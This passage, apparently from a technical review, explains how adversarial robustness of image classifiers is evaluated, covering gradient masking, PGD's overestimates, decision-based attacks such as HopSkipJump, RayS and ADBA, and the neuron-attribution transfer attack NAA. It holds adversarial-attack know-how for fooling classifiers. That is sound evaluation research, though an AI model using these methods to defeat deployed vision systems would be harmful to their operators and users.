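The networks differ in size, too. TRADES and Sensible use a 34-layer wide residual network, Regularization uses the much smaller ResNet-18, and the others use a 28-layer wide network. OAAT, another defence that Liu and colleagues tested, had a robust accuracy of 57.98% under A3 on the 34-layer network and 51.02% on ResNet-18. Network size could therefore plausibly account for about seven of the 52 points by which Regularization trails TRADES.

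The attack budgets also differed slightly, because Liu and colleagues attacked TRADES at 0.031, as its designers had done, and the other six networks at 8/255, which is about 1% more. If robust accuracy falls at a constant rate as the budget grows, the smaller budget raises TRADES's score by about 0.4 points.

The four defences' clean accuracy, between 90% and 91.5%, does not seem to justify their lower robustness, because TRADES can also trade robustness for clean accuracy. With the weight reduced from 6 to 1, its clean accuracy rose to 88.64% and its robust accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD was still 48.90%. A stronger attack would probably lower that second figure by a few points, but it is more than twelve points above the A3 result for any of the four.

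### Why PGD failed on them

Much of the problem was PGD's starting point. The PGD and ODI runs differed in little else, and switching to ODI lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 points for TRADES and 0.3 for AWP. It fell by 11.7 points for Feature Scatter, 12.9 for Sensible, 17.4 for Interpolation and 33.0 for Regularization. Extra iterations did not make up the difference. In a separate test on Feature Scatter, with five runs of 100 iterations, PGD left 52.98% of images correctly classified and ODI left 38.56%.

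Liu and colleagues also recorded which starting directions led to successful attacks. On most networks, these directions lowered the true class's logit and raised that of the wrong class, as expected. On Feature Scatter and Interpolation, they raised both on average. On Regularization, they raised the true class's logit and lowered the wrong one, so successful attacks tended to start by moving away from misclassification. Nothing would lead a gradient attack that begins near the original image to move this way first. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason. These results are averages over successful attacks and don't show what in the training caused any masking.

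Croce and Hein tested three of the four defences using the networks the designers released, so faulty reproduction can't explain the results. Their figures separate the effects of the step size, the loss and the choice of target class. The PGD and untargeted APGD runs used 100 iterations and five restarts.

| Attack | TRADES | Feature Scatter | Interpolation | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, step of a tenth of the budget | 55.28 | 67.38 | 71.69 | 59.16 |
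| PGD, cross-entropy, step of twice the budget | 56.24 | 57.31 | 62.52 | 51.29 |
| PGD, DLR, step of twice the budget | 55.28 | 46.57 | 46.72 | 48.09 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 54.04 | 48.96 | 49.40 | 48.41 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.10 | 37.29 | 37.54 | 35.93 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08 | 36.64 | 36.45 | 34.22 |

The TRADES column spans about three points. In the other columns, steps large enough to cross the whole permitted range lower accuracy by 8 to 10 points, which fits the finding that the attack has to get away from the neighbourhood of its starting point, the original image. Targeting one wrong class at a time lowers accuracy by about another 12 points, compared with 0.9 for TRADES. The targeted attack runs for more iterations in total (900 against 500), but its small effect on TRADES suggests that the extra iterations are not the main reason for the larger drops.

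Label smoothing may explain why targets matter so much, at least for Feature Scatter. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$-(1-p_y)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i.$$

If the network has learned to give the true class a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine others about 0.056, this gradient pushes towards all nine rivals equally. Their directions partly cancel, so the push towards any single rival is weak. An untargeted margin loss has a related problem, because it follows whichever rival is currently highest, and this can change from step to step when the nine are nearly level. A targeted attack keeps pushing towards the same class. This explanation is an inference from the training recipe, and confirming it would require an experiment that varied only the smoothing.

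One of Zhang and Wang's own experiments also suggests that some of Feature Scatter's apparent robustness may have come from its other training settings. They trained a network on images with random noise in place of feature scattering and kept all other settings, including the smoothing. It scored 29.9% under twenty steps of PGD and 18.3% under a hundred, whereas an ordinary network scored zero under both. Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial images in training, and the steep fall with extra steps suggests that much of the 29.9% was an overestimate.

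The same paper contained other warning signs. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, increasing PGD from twenty steps to a hundred lowered Feature Scatter's robust accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, but lowered that of Mądry and colleagues' method only from 47.9% to 46.0%. The lead shrank from 15 points to six, and the attack on Feature Scatter had plainly not converged. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss at twenty steps lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy by eight points and left the baseline's unchanged. Zhang and Wang used transfer attacks to check for a degenerate solution. The network kept about 89% accuracy against images built on an undefended surrogate and about 80% against images built on a second Feature Scatter network. They took this as reassurance, but a transfer test is much easier to pass than a white-box one.

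Square Attack would have been a better check. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced accuracy to 59.12% for Feature Scatter and 66.88% for Interpolation, while a single run of APGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.42% and 71.40%. Square Attack uses random search, and a random search that beats a gradient attack is one of the usual symptoms of gradient masking. Sensible did not show this symptom, since Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 61.30% and APGD to 56.64%. AutoAttack's automatic warning would not have appeared for any of the three networks, because targeted APGD lowered accuracy much further than Square Attack on each.

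### Two leads that survived

MART concentrates on training images that the network misclassifies, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. PGD overestimated the robustness of these two defences far less. Robust accuracy was 1.9 points lower under A3 than under PGD for MART and 0.6 points lower for AWP, compared with 1.0 for TRADES.

MART's lead over TRADES shrank from 8.6 points to 3.2. More than half of MART's drop in accuracy was between the claimed 65.04% and the 58.09% that Liu and colleagues measured with PGD, so the original figure probably came from a weaker attack. AWP's lead grew from 3.6 points to 7.0. Its claimed accuracy of 60.04% is identical to its AutoAttack figure, which suggests that its designers used AutoAttack from the start. They compared that result with a TRADES figure that was more than three points too high. With both networks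 tested under AutoAttack, the lead was 6.96 points, and under A3 it was 6.97.

Any lead that MART and AWP keep over TRADES under stronger attacks may not come from the new methods, because their networks trained on extra unlabelled images and the TRADES network did not. A fairer baseline is the network by Carmon and colleagues, which also used unlabelled images and has the same 28-layer architecture and budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under A3 is 59.42%. MART is 3.2 points lower and AWP is 0.6 points higher, with the latter difference within one standard error if the two figures are treated as independent.

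## The Boundary Attack and its faster successors

PGD missed many adversarial images for Feature Scatter and Interpolation, apparently because the gradients it followed were poor guides. A decision-based attack avoids this problem because it works only from predicted labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first such attack that was effective against deep networks on natural photographs. Their Boundary Attack moves along the boundary between the images that a network labels correctly and those that it gets wrong. (AutoAttack's FAB also has "boundary" in its name but relies on gradients.)

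### How the attack works

The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and search for a mistake nearby. To find a starting point, the program generates images with random pixel values until the network gives one a wrong label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the program starts from a photograph of that class instead. The program then repeats three steps.

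1. The program takes a random step sideways. The length of the step is a small fraction of the current distance to the original. The program then projects the image back onto the sphere around the original on which it started, so the distance stays the same.
2. If the network still misclassifies the image, the program moves it slightly inward, straight towards the original.
3. If the network misclassifies this image too, it becomes the new position. Otherwise the program goes back to the old position and draws another direction.

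Suppose the current image is at an L2 distance of 40 from the original, and the sideways and inward steps are 10% and 1% of the current distance. The sideways step has a length of 4 and leaves the distance at 40, and a successful inward step reduces it to 39.6. After a hundred successful inward steps, the distance would be about 15.

The program adjusts both fractions as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of random sideways steps should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be approximately flat over their length, so the program shortens them. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. It also raises or lowers the inward fraction according to how often inward steps succeed. Near the closest point on the boundary, almost any inward step crosses back into the correctly classified region, so the inward fraction shrinks towards zero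 and the attack has converged. It may have found only a local minimum. In ten runs on the same image, Brendel and colleagues' attack ended at two different solutions, which were about equally far from the original.

Brendel and colleagues score an attack by the squared L2 length of the change it makes to an image, divided by the number of pixel values, and take the median over the test images. A lower score means a smaller change. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, scored $5.6\times10^{-6}$, slightly better than two gradient attacks, DeepFool ($5.8\times10^{-6}$) and the Carlini–Wagner attack ($7.5\times10^{-6}$). On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool did better, with a score of $0.75\times10^{-7}$ against $1.0\times10^{-7}$ for the Boundary Attack.

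### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016, and for a short time it looked very strong. Gradient attacks that had succeeded on nearly every image succeeded on about 0.5% of them. The method uses a softmax with a temperature $T$,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where a high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The designer first trains a network, the teacher, at a high temperature. A second network of the same design, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, also at the high temperature. Once training is over, the designer sets the student's temperature to 1 and puts it to use.

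The apparent robustness comes from this last change. During training, the softmax divides every logit by $T$, so the student needs logits about $T$ times larger than usual to reach the same probabilities. At a temperature of 1, these larger logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax saturates. The cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero, so FGSM, which moves each pixel value according to the gradient's sign, leaves the image unchanged.

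The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. Brendel and colleagues ran it on standard and distilled networks of the same design and obtained the following median scores.

| Network | FGSM | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $5.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | fails | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| MNIST, standard | $4.2\times10^{-2}$ | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ |
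| MNIST, distilled | fails | $4.2\times10^{-3}$ |

These scores are easier to judge as L2 distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 the median distance is $\sqrt{3072\times 5.6\times10^{-6}}\approx 0.13$ for the standard network and 0.20 for the distilled one. The MNIST medians are about 1.7 and 1.8. Brendel and colleagues call the distances fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is plainly right on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the median distance rose by about half, and the table doesn't show whether the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool or the attack did worse on it. Even so, at any L2 budget above 0.20 the Boundary Attack fools at least half of the images on both CIFAR-10 networks, whereas FGSM fools none on the distilled one.

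### From distances to robust accuracy

PGD takes a budget and returns success or failure. The Boundary Attack returns a distance, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, set out how to turn such distances into robust accuracy. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest misclassifying change that the attack found for image $i$, then the robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

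An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has a distance of zero. For every other image, the attack can only overestimate the minimum distance, so the formula gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as any attack does.

Here are five invented images, with L-infinity distances in pixel levels out of 255.

| Image | Distance after 1,000 queries | Distance after 20,000 queries |
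|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 14 | 7 |
| D | 20 | 9 |
| E | 30 | 12 |

At the usual budget of 8 levels, images C, D and E count as robust after 1,000 queries, so robust accuracy is 60%. After 20,000 queries, only D and E count as robust, and robust accuracy falls to 40%. The extra queries shortened four of the distances, but only image C's fell from above 8 to below it. At a budget of 10 levels, the same queries would have lowered robust accuracy from 60% to 20%. The median distance halved from 14 to 7, but the two medians alone are not enough to calculate any of these percentages.

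One run of such an attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, which is useful because the more robust of two networks at a small budget can be the less robust at a larger one. Scionis and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, changing the L2 budget from RobustBench's value moved 17 defences by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

Papers on decision-based attacks often report a success rate instead, counted over the images that the network classified correctly to begin with. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give the conversion:

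robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

A success rate of 40% on a network with a clean accuracy of 90% therefore means a robust accuracy of 54%.

The Boundary Attack is hard to use in practice because it needs so many queries. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, it took about 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge, so a test on 1,000 images would take 1.2 billion. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's online image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, at which rate 1.2 million queries take about eleven hours. The attack's changes to an image become too small to see long before it converges, so most researchers stop it at a query budget, the largest number of labels it may request for one image. The measured distances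 then depend on this budget as well as on the network.

### HopSkipJump

When a step of the Boundary Attack lands on the wrong side, the program discards it and learns very little from the query. Chen and colleagues' attack, HopSkipJump, uses the unsuccessful queries too. Let $\phi(x)$ be +1 if the network misclassifies $x$ and −1 if it doesn't. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary, the program draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1, takes a tiny step of size $\delta$ along each, and averages the directions with the answers as signs:

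$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

Here $S$ is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so $S$ is zero at the boundary. A two-dimensional example shows why the average points in a useful direction. The boundary is vertical, and all the misclassified images are on its right. Steps up-right and down-right return +1 and keep their direction. Steps up-left and down-left return −1, which reverses them into down-right and up-right. The vertical parts cancel in the sum, so the average points right, into the misclassified region. Chen and colleagues prove that as $\delta$ shrinks, the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient of $S$ at the boundary.

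In practice the starting point lies slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the answers are +1. The program corrects for this by subtracting the average answer $\bar\phi$ from each one:

$$\widehat{\nabla S}(x_t)=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b.$$

If 80 of 100 answers are +1, the average is 0.6. The common answers then get a weight of 0.4 and the rare ones −1.6, which makes sense because the rare answers carry more information about where the boundary lies.

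Each round of the attack begins with a binary search along the line to the original, which brings the current image to the boundary. The attack then estimates the gradient, using 100 directions in the first round and more in later rounds. Finally, it steps along the estimate, halving the step until the network misclassifies the result. The L-infinity version uses only the sign of each component of the estimate and clips each pixel value instead of moving along a straight line.

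On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median L-infinity distances, converted to pixel levels, were as follows.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 27 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 1 |

With a budget of 8 levels and 5,000 queries, more than half of the images would count as robust under the Boundary Attack, even though this network had no defence.

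Chen and colleagues also used HopSkipJump to attack three defended MNIST networks at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On a distilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. The second network used region-based classification, which labels many random points around the image and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, and with 10,000 to 50,000 it did about as well as BPDA, a white-box attack suited to this kind of defence. For this network, Chen and colleagues had to make the binary search coarser because the random votes blurred the boundary. The third network had adversarial training, and HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, which left a robust accuracy of 87.58%.

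### RayS and the defences that had fooled PGD

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) dropped gradient estimation and designed an attack for the L-infinity norm. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full budget, and earlier experiments had shown that successful PGD attacks mostly end up doing so. RayS therefore considers only directions in which every value goes up or down by the same amount. There are $2^{3072}$ of these on CIFAR-10, so the attack has to search them selectively.

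The attack starts with the direction that raises every pixel value and finds the distance at which the label changes. It then reverses the sign of one block of values at a time, first the whole image, then halves, quarters and so on, because neighbouring values often need to move the same way. For each new direction, it makes a single query at the shortest distance found so far. If the network classifies that image correctly, the attack drops the direction. Otherwise it runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance. The single query can miss a direction that enters the misclassified region early and leaves it again, which makes the attack a little weaker but never invalid. The user only has to choose the number of queries.

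On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, RayS had a success rate of 99.8%, barely above HopSkipJump's 99.7%. Its results on defended networks are more interesting because Chen and Gu included three of the defences that later lost their leads over TRADES. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and allowed each decision-based attack 40,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with both versions of PGD run for 100 steps.

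| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| Sensible | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scatter | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

RayS was slightly weaker than PGD on the first two networks. On the other three (Sensible, Feature Scatter and Interpolation), it lowered robust accuracy by 18, 26 and 28 points more than PGD with cross-entropy did. These three led TRADES by 4, 14 and 19 points under PGD but trailed it by 15, 13 and 10 under RayS. They later trailed it by 16 to 19 points under AutoAttack, which indicates that the ordering under RayS, which uses only labels, was correct and the one under PGD, a standard white-box attack, was wrong.

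RayS still overestimated robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack, by about 4 points for TRADES and about 8 to 10 points for the other three. It therefore understated how far the other three trailed TRADES.

A less efficient attack can change how defenses rank. HopSkipJump puts ordinary adversarial training 5 points ahead of TRADES, although every other attack in the table puts TRADES ahead. On 1,000 images, this gap is more than two standard errors. It comes from counting how many distances exceed 0.031. Chen and Gu also averaged the distances over all test images, and by that measure HopSkipJump put TRADES first, with 0.064 against 0.060.

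### Gradient masking or a badly run attack

When a decision-based attack outperforms a white-box attack, it is a common symptom of gradient masking. This proves that the white-box attack missed adversarial images, but not that masking was the cause.

On Feature Scatter, robust accuracy was 70.4% under PGD with cross-entropy loss and 44.5% under RayS. Changing only PGD's loss to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy to 54.8%, closing about 16 points of the 26-point gap. Targeted APGD, which also follows gradients, lowered robust accuracy further than RayS on all three defences. Their gradients therefore contained plenty of useful information, which PGD with its standard settings had used poorly.

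Chen and Gu offer an explanation that fits these results. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so two altered images can have the same loss even though one has a rival class almost as probable as the true one and the other has its remaining probability spread thinly over nine classes. The first image is closer to being misclassified, but PGD with this loss doesn't favor it. RayS compares images that are already on the boundary, where the one closer to the original is always better. This doesn't explain why PGD with the margin loss also failed on Interpolation, where it left 68.9% accuracy.

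A white-box attack sometimes does worse than a decision-based one only because it was run too briefly. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded 11.0% of the time and BIM, an iterative gradient attack much like PGD, 7.4%, which leaves robust accuracy at about 88% and 91% respectively. Mądry and colleagues had seen a drop of similar size on their own MNIST network just by giving PGD more steps and restarts, and Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump's figure as close to the best white-box results on this network. A gap of 3.5 points over one BIM run is therefore weak evidence of gradient masking. Before concluding that the network masks its gradients, a tester should rerun the gradient attack with more restarts, larger steps and a targeted loss, and see whether the gap closes.

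PGD can also overestimate robustness when HopSkipJump does no better. PGD badly overestimated the robustness of Interpolation, Feature Scatter and Sensible. HopSkipJump clearly beat it on Interpolation, but tied with it on Feature Scatter and did 6.5 points worse on Sensible. A tester who used HopSkipJump as the only check would therefore have suspected only Interpolation.

### ADBA and the attacks of 2026

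RayS uses most of its queries to measure distances precisely. Each of its binary searches took about ten queries in experiments by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024). In *ADBA*, they observed that an attacker can choose the better of two directions without knowing the distance to the boundary in either. Their program tests both directions at the same distance. If the network misclassifies exactly one of the two images, that image's direction has the closer boundary, and the comparison ends. If it misclassifies both, the program tries a shorter distance, and if it misclassifies neither, a longer one.

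The best trial distance is the median of the likely boundary distances. Let $a$ be the probability that a direction's boundary lies within the trial distance. If the two directions are independent, the probability that exactly one succeeds is $2a(1-a)$, which is largest at $a=\tfrac12$, where it equals one half. The expected number of trials is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2,$$

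and at two queries per trial a comparison costs four queries. The version of the attack that estimates the median, ADBA-md, used between 3.4 and 3.9 per round in practice, because the program sometimes rejects both directions at the first trial.

On an undefended ResNet-50 at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% of 1,000 images and needed 686 queries on average. RayS succeeded on 98.8% and needed 1,244. ADBA stops as soon as an image is within the chosen budget and keeps only a rough upper limit on the distance, so a tester who wants the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget has to run it again for each smaller budget. Wang and colleagues' main experiments cover six ImageNet networks, none with a defence, so they do not compare any defence with a baseline.

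*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting point. RayS and ADBA both begin by raising every pixel value equally, which is rarely close to the best direction. DPAttack begins with a random pattern whose mix of coarse and fine detail follows the statistics of the image. Generating the pattern requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along such a pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting direction. DPAttack then reverses the sign of whole patches of the pattern instead of dividing the image into equal blocks regardless of its content.

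They report that DPAttack also outperforms earlier decision-based attacks on adversarially trained networks. On these networks, choosing the scale of the pattern takes about 25 queries per image, compared with 15 on standard networks, and a second starting direction based on colour gives small gains. Outperforming other decision-based attacks does not show how close DPAttack comes to AutoAttack on the same networks, and a tester would need that comparison to use DPAttack for ranking defences.

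Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that attacks of the RayS type can approach the performance of FGSM with enough queries. However, FGSM is a weak standard for adversarially trained networks, on which many-step PGD does much better. RayS may still do better than FGSM, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### When a defence holds up

The same 2026 tests give attack success rates on an undefended ResNet-50 at different query budgets. Subtracting each rate from 100 gives the percentage accuracy under attack on the 200 test images.

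| Queries per image | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 45.0 |
| 200 | 82.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| 1,000 | 79.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that this network has no robustness at a budget of 0.05 on these images. Yet a test with only 200 queries of RayS would give it a robust accuracy of 49%, about as high as many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks score under PGD. A claim that a defence "withstands decision-based attacks" therefore means little unless it includes the number of queries.

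The norm an attack is designed for matters as much. In Chen and Gu's L-infinity tests, Sign-OPT, a decision-based attack built for L2 distances, had the same 40,000 queries as RayS but left all five networks with 84% to 88% accuracy, at most 7 points below their clean accuracy. A change that is small in L2 can easily exceed an L-infinity limit. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 length of 0.13 could be a shift of 0.6 levels in every pixel value, or of 33 levels in just one, which is four times the usual L-infinity limit. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the Boundary Attack, which minimises L2 distance, was useless for judging their adversarially trained MNIST network under an L-infinity limit.

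Attacks don't always perform as their designers reported, so a robust accuracy may be unreliable even when the norm and query budget are stated. HopSkipJump's column barely changes after 1,000 queries. In two earlier tests, by Chen and Gu and by Wang and colleagues, it had success rates of only 19.9% and 12.7% on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries. But in Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's own test on an undefended 50-layer ResNet, the median L-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of the distances were well below 0.05. They used 100 images and different trained weights, but sampling error can't explain so large a gap. The most likely cause is different code or settings. A defender who runs someone else's attack and gets a high robust accuracy should first check that the attack reproduces its published results on an ordinary network.

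Plotting robust accuracy against the number of queries shows whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped. Chen and Gu did this for their five networks, and the curves for RayS levelled off after about 10,000 of its 40,000 queries. An attack can level off even though there are adversarial images it has not found. RayS left TRADES at 57.3% robust accuracy, and more queries would hardly have changed that, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08%.

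## The Neuron Attribution-based Attack and other attacks on hidden layers

PGD and the decision-based attacks use only the output of a network's last layer. Each hidden layer before it turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations, and the unit that computes one activation is a neuron. Several attacks try to disturb these activations. "Neuron-based attack" has no fixed meaning and could refer to any of them. The best known is the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* for targets that the attacker cannot inspect.

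NAA is a transfer attack. Images that ordinary gradient attacks build on a surrogate often fail on the target because they exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. But networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar features in their hidden layers, so an image that destroys those features in the surrogate is more likely to fool the target too.

### Measuring how much each neuron matters

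The simplest attack of this kind, NRDM, pushes all the activations in a layer as far as possible from their original values. This is wasteful, because the attacker wants to weaken the neurons that support the correct label and strengthen those that oppose it. FDA lowers the activations above the layer's average and raises those below it, but otherwise treats all neurons as equally important. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) of 2021 weights each neuron. It deletes random pixels from copies of the image, averages the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron over those copies, and multiplies this average by the neuron's activation.

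Zhang and colleagues object that gradients taken at or near the original image suffer from saturation. If a neuron's activation has already led the network to label a picture confidently as a mouse, a small change in that activation hardly affects the output. The neuron's gradient is then close to zero, even though the neuron is the main reason for the label.

Their remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images running from black to the full photograph. Let $F$ be the network's score for the true label, $x$ the photograph, $x'$ a black image, and $x_\alpha=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ the images in between. The total attribution is

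$$A=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus this equals $F(x)-F(x')$, which is roughly $F(x)$ if the black image scores about zero. Now take one hidden layer with neurons $y_j$. The pixels affect the score only through these neurons, so the chain rule splits the total into one share per neuron:

$$A_{y_j}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_\alpha)\left[\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\right]d\alpha .$$

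The fraction in front is how sensitive the score is to the neuron. The bracketed term is how fast the neuron's activation changes as the image brightens. The shares add up to $A$ whichever layer the attacker picks.

Computing the bracket requires a separate gradient calculation for each neuron, nearly a million for each image along the path by Zhang and colleagues' count. They avoid this with an assumption. Write $a_m$ for the sensitivity and $b_m$ for the speed at the $m$-th of $n$ evenly spaced images. For any two such sequences,

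$$\frac1n\sum_m a_m b_m=\bar a\,\bar b+\mathrm{cov}(a,b).$$

If the covariance is zero, the average of the products is just the product of the averages. The average speed over the whole path is the total change in activation, so

$$A_{y_j}\approx (y_j-y'_j)\cdot \mathrm{IA}_j,\qquad \mathrm{IA}_j=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m),$$

where $y'_j$ is the neuron's activation on the black image. One backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer, so the calculation needs only $n$ passes. Zhang and colleagues use 30.

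Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the sensitivity depends on the layers after $y$ and the speed on the layers before it. This argument is weak because both change along the same series of brightening images. A neuron that rises early, while the score is still sensitive to it, has a positive covariance, and the formula understates its contribution. They suggest that the simplification may even help transfer, since it ignores details of how the two halves of the surrogate work together. Testing this directly would require the exact attributions, which they consider to take too much computation.

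### The attack, with three neurons

In this invented example, the layer has three neurons and the path has only two images, an image halfway between black and the photograph, and the photograph itself.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on black image | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation on photograph | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Change | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient halfway | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
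| Gradient at photograph | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average gradient | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 2.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Neuron 1 contributes most to the correct label, but it has saturated by the time the photograph reaches full brightness. Multiplying its activation by the gradient at the photograph would give only 0.4, so neuron 2, at −0.6, would look more important.

The zero-covariance assumption also changes the attribution in this example. Suppose neuron 1 changes at a rate of 6 at the halfway image and 2 at the photograph, which average to its total change of 4. Its exact attribution on these two images would be $(0.9\times6+0.1\times2)/2=2.8$, while the approximation gives 2.0.

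The attack computes the average gradients once, then alters the pixels to minimize the sum of the attributions, which starts at 1.1. To lower the sum, it reduces the activations of neurons 1 and 3, whose average gradients are positive, and raises that of neuron 2, whose average gradient is negative. If the altered image produces activations of 1, 5 and 0, the changes from the black image are 1, 4 and −2, the attributions are 0.5, −1.2 and −0.6, and the sum is −1.3.

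The full method allows different weights for positive and negative attributions:

$$\mathrm{WA}=\sum_{A_{y_j}\ge0}f_p(A_{y_j})-\gamma\sum_{A_{y_j}<0}f_n(-A_{y_j}).$$

With $\gamma=2$ and no further transformation, the starting sum in the example would be $2.0-2\times0.9=0.2$. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$, and logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials for $f_p$ and $f_n$. The best setting was $\gamma=1$ with linear functions, which reduces WA to the plain sum. The published method therefore includes the weighting, but it has no effect in the version they compared with other attacks.

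The program takes its steps by the momentum iterative method (MIM), a gradient attack that adds up the gradients from all its iterations:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x \mathrm{WA}}{\|\nabla_x \mathrm{WA}\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers WA, whereas PGD raises a loss. With a budget of 16 levels and ten iterations, each step is 1.6 levels. Momentum improves transfer because it smooths out directions that help only briefly on the surrogate.

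### The results of 2022

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified when the surrogate was an ordinary Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015. The last two columns are for defended versions of Inception-v3. One of them, ens3, was trained partly on adversarial images built on several networks.

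| Attack | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0 | 41.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| NRDM | 90.9 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.9 | 19.3 | 8.9 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.2 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| NAA | 98.1 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 50.5 |

MIM, which attacks the output, did best on the surrogate but much worse than NAA on other models. Attacking a hidden layer did not guarantee an improvement over MIM, since NRDM and FDA both did worse than it on ens3. FIA and NAA, which also estimate how much each neuron matters, produced the large gains.

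On the same images and with the same surrogate and budget, ens3 had a robust accuracy of 84.0% under MIM and 49.5% under NAA. The MIM figure therefore overestimates its robustness by at least 34.5 points.

NAA's success also depended on the surrogate and the layer attacked. With a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate, its success rate on ens3 rose from 50.5% to 61.6%. Attacks on middle layers transferred best. Attacks on deep layers worked very well on the surrogate but overfitted to it. Zhang and colleagues think that shallow layers hold low-level features with less influence on the output.

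### The 2023 benchmark

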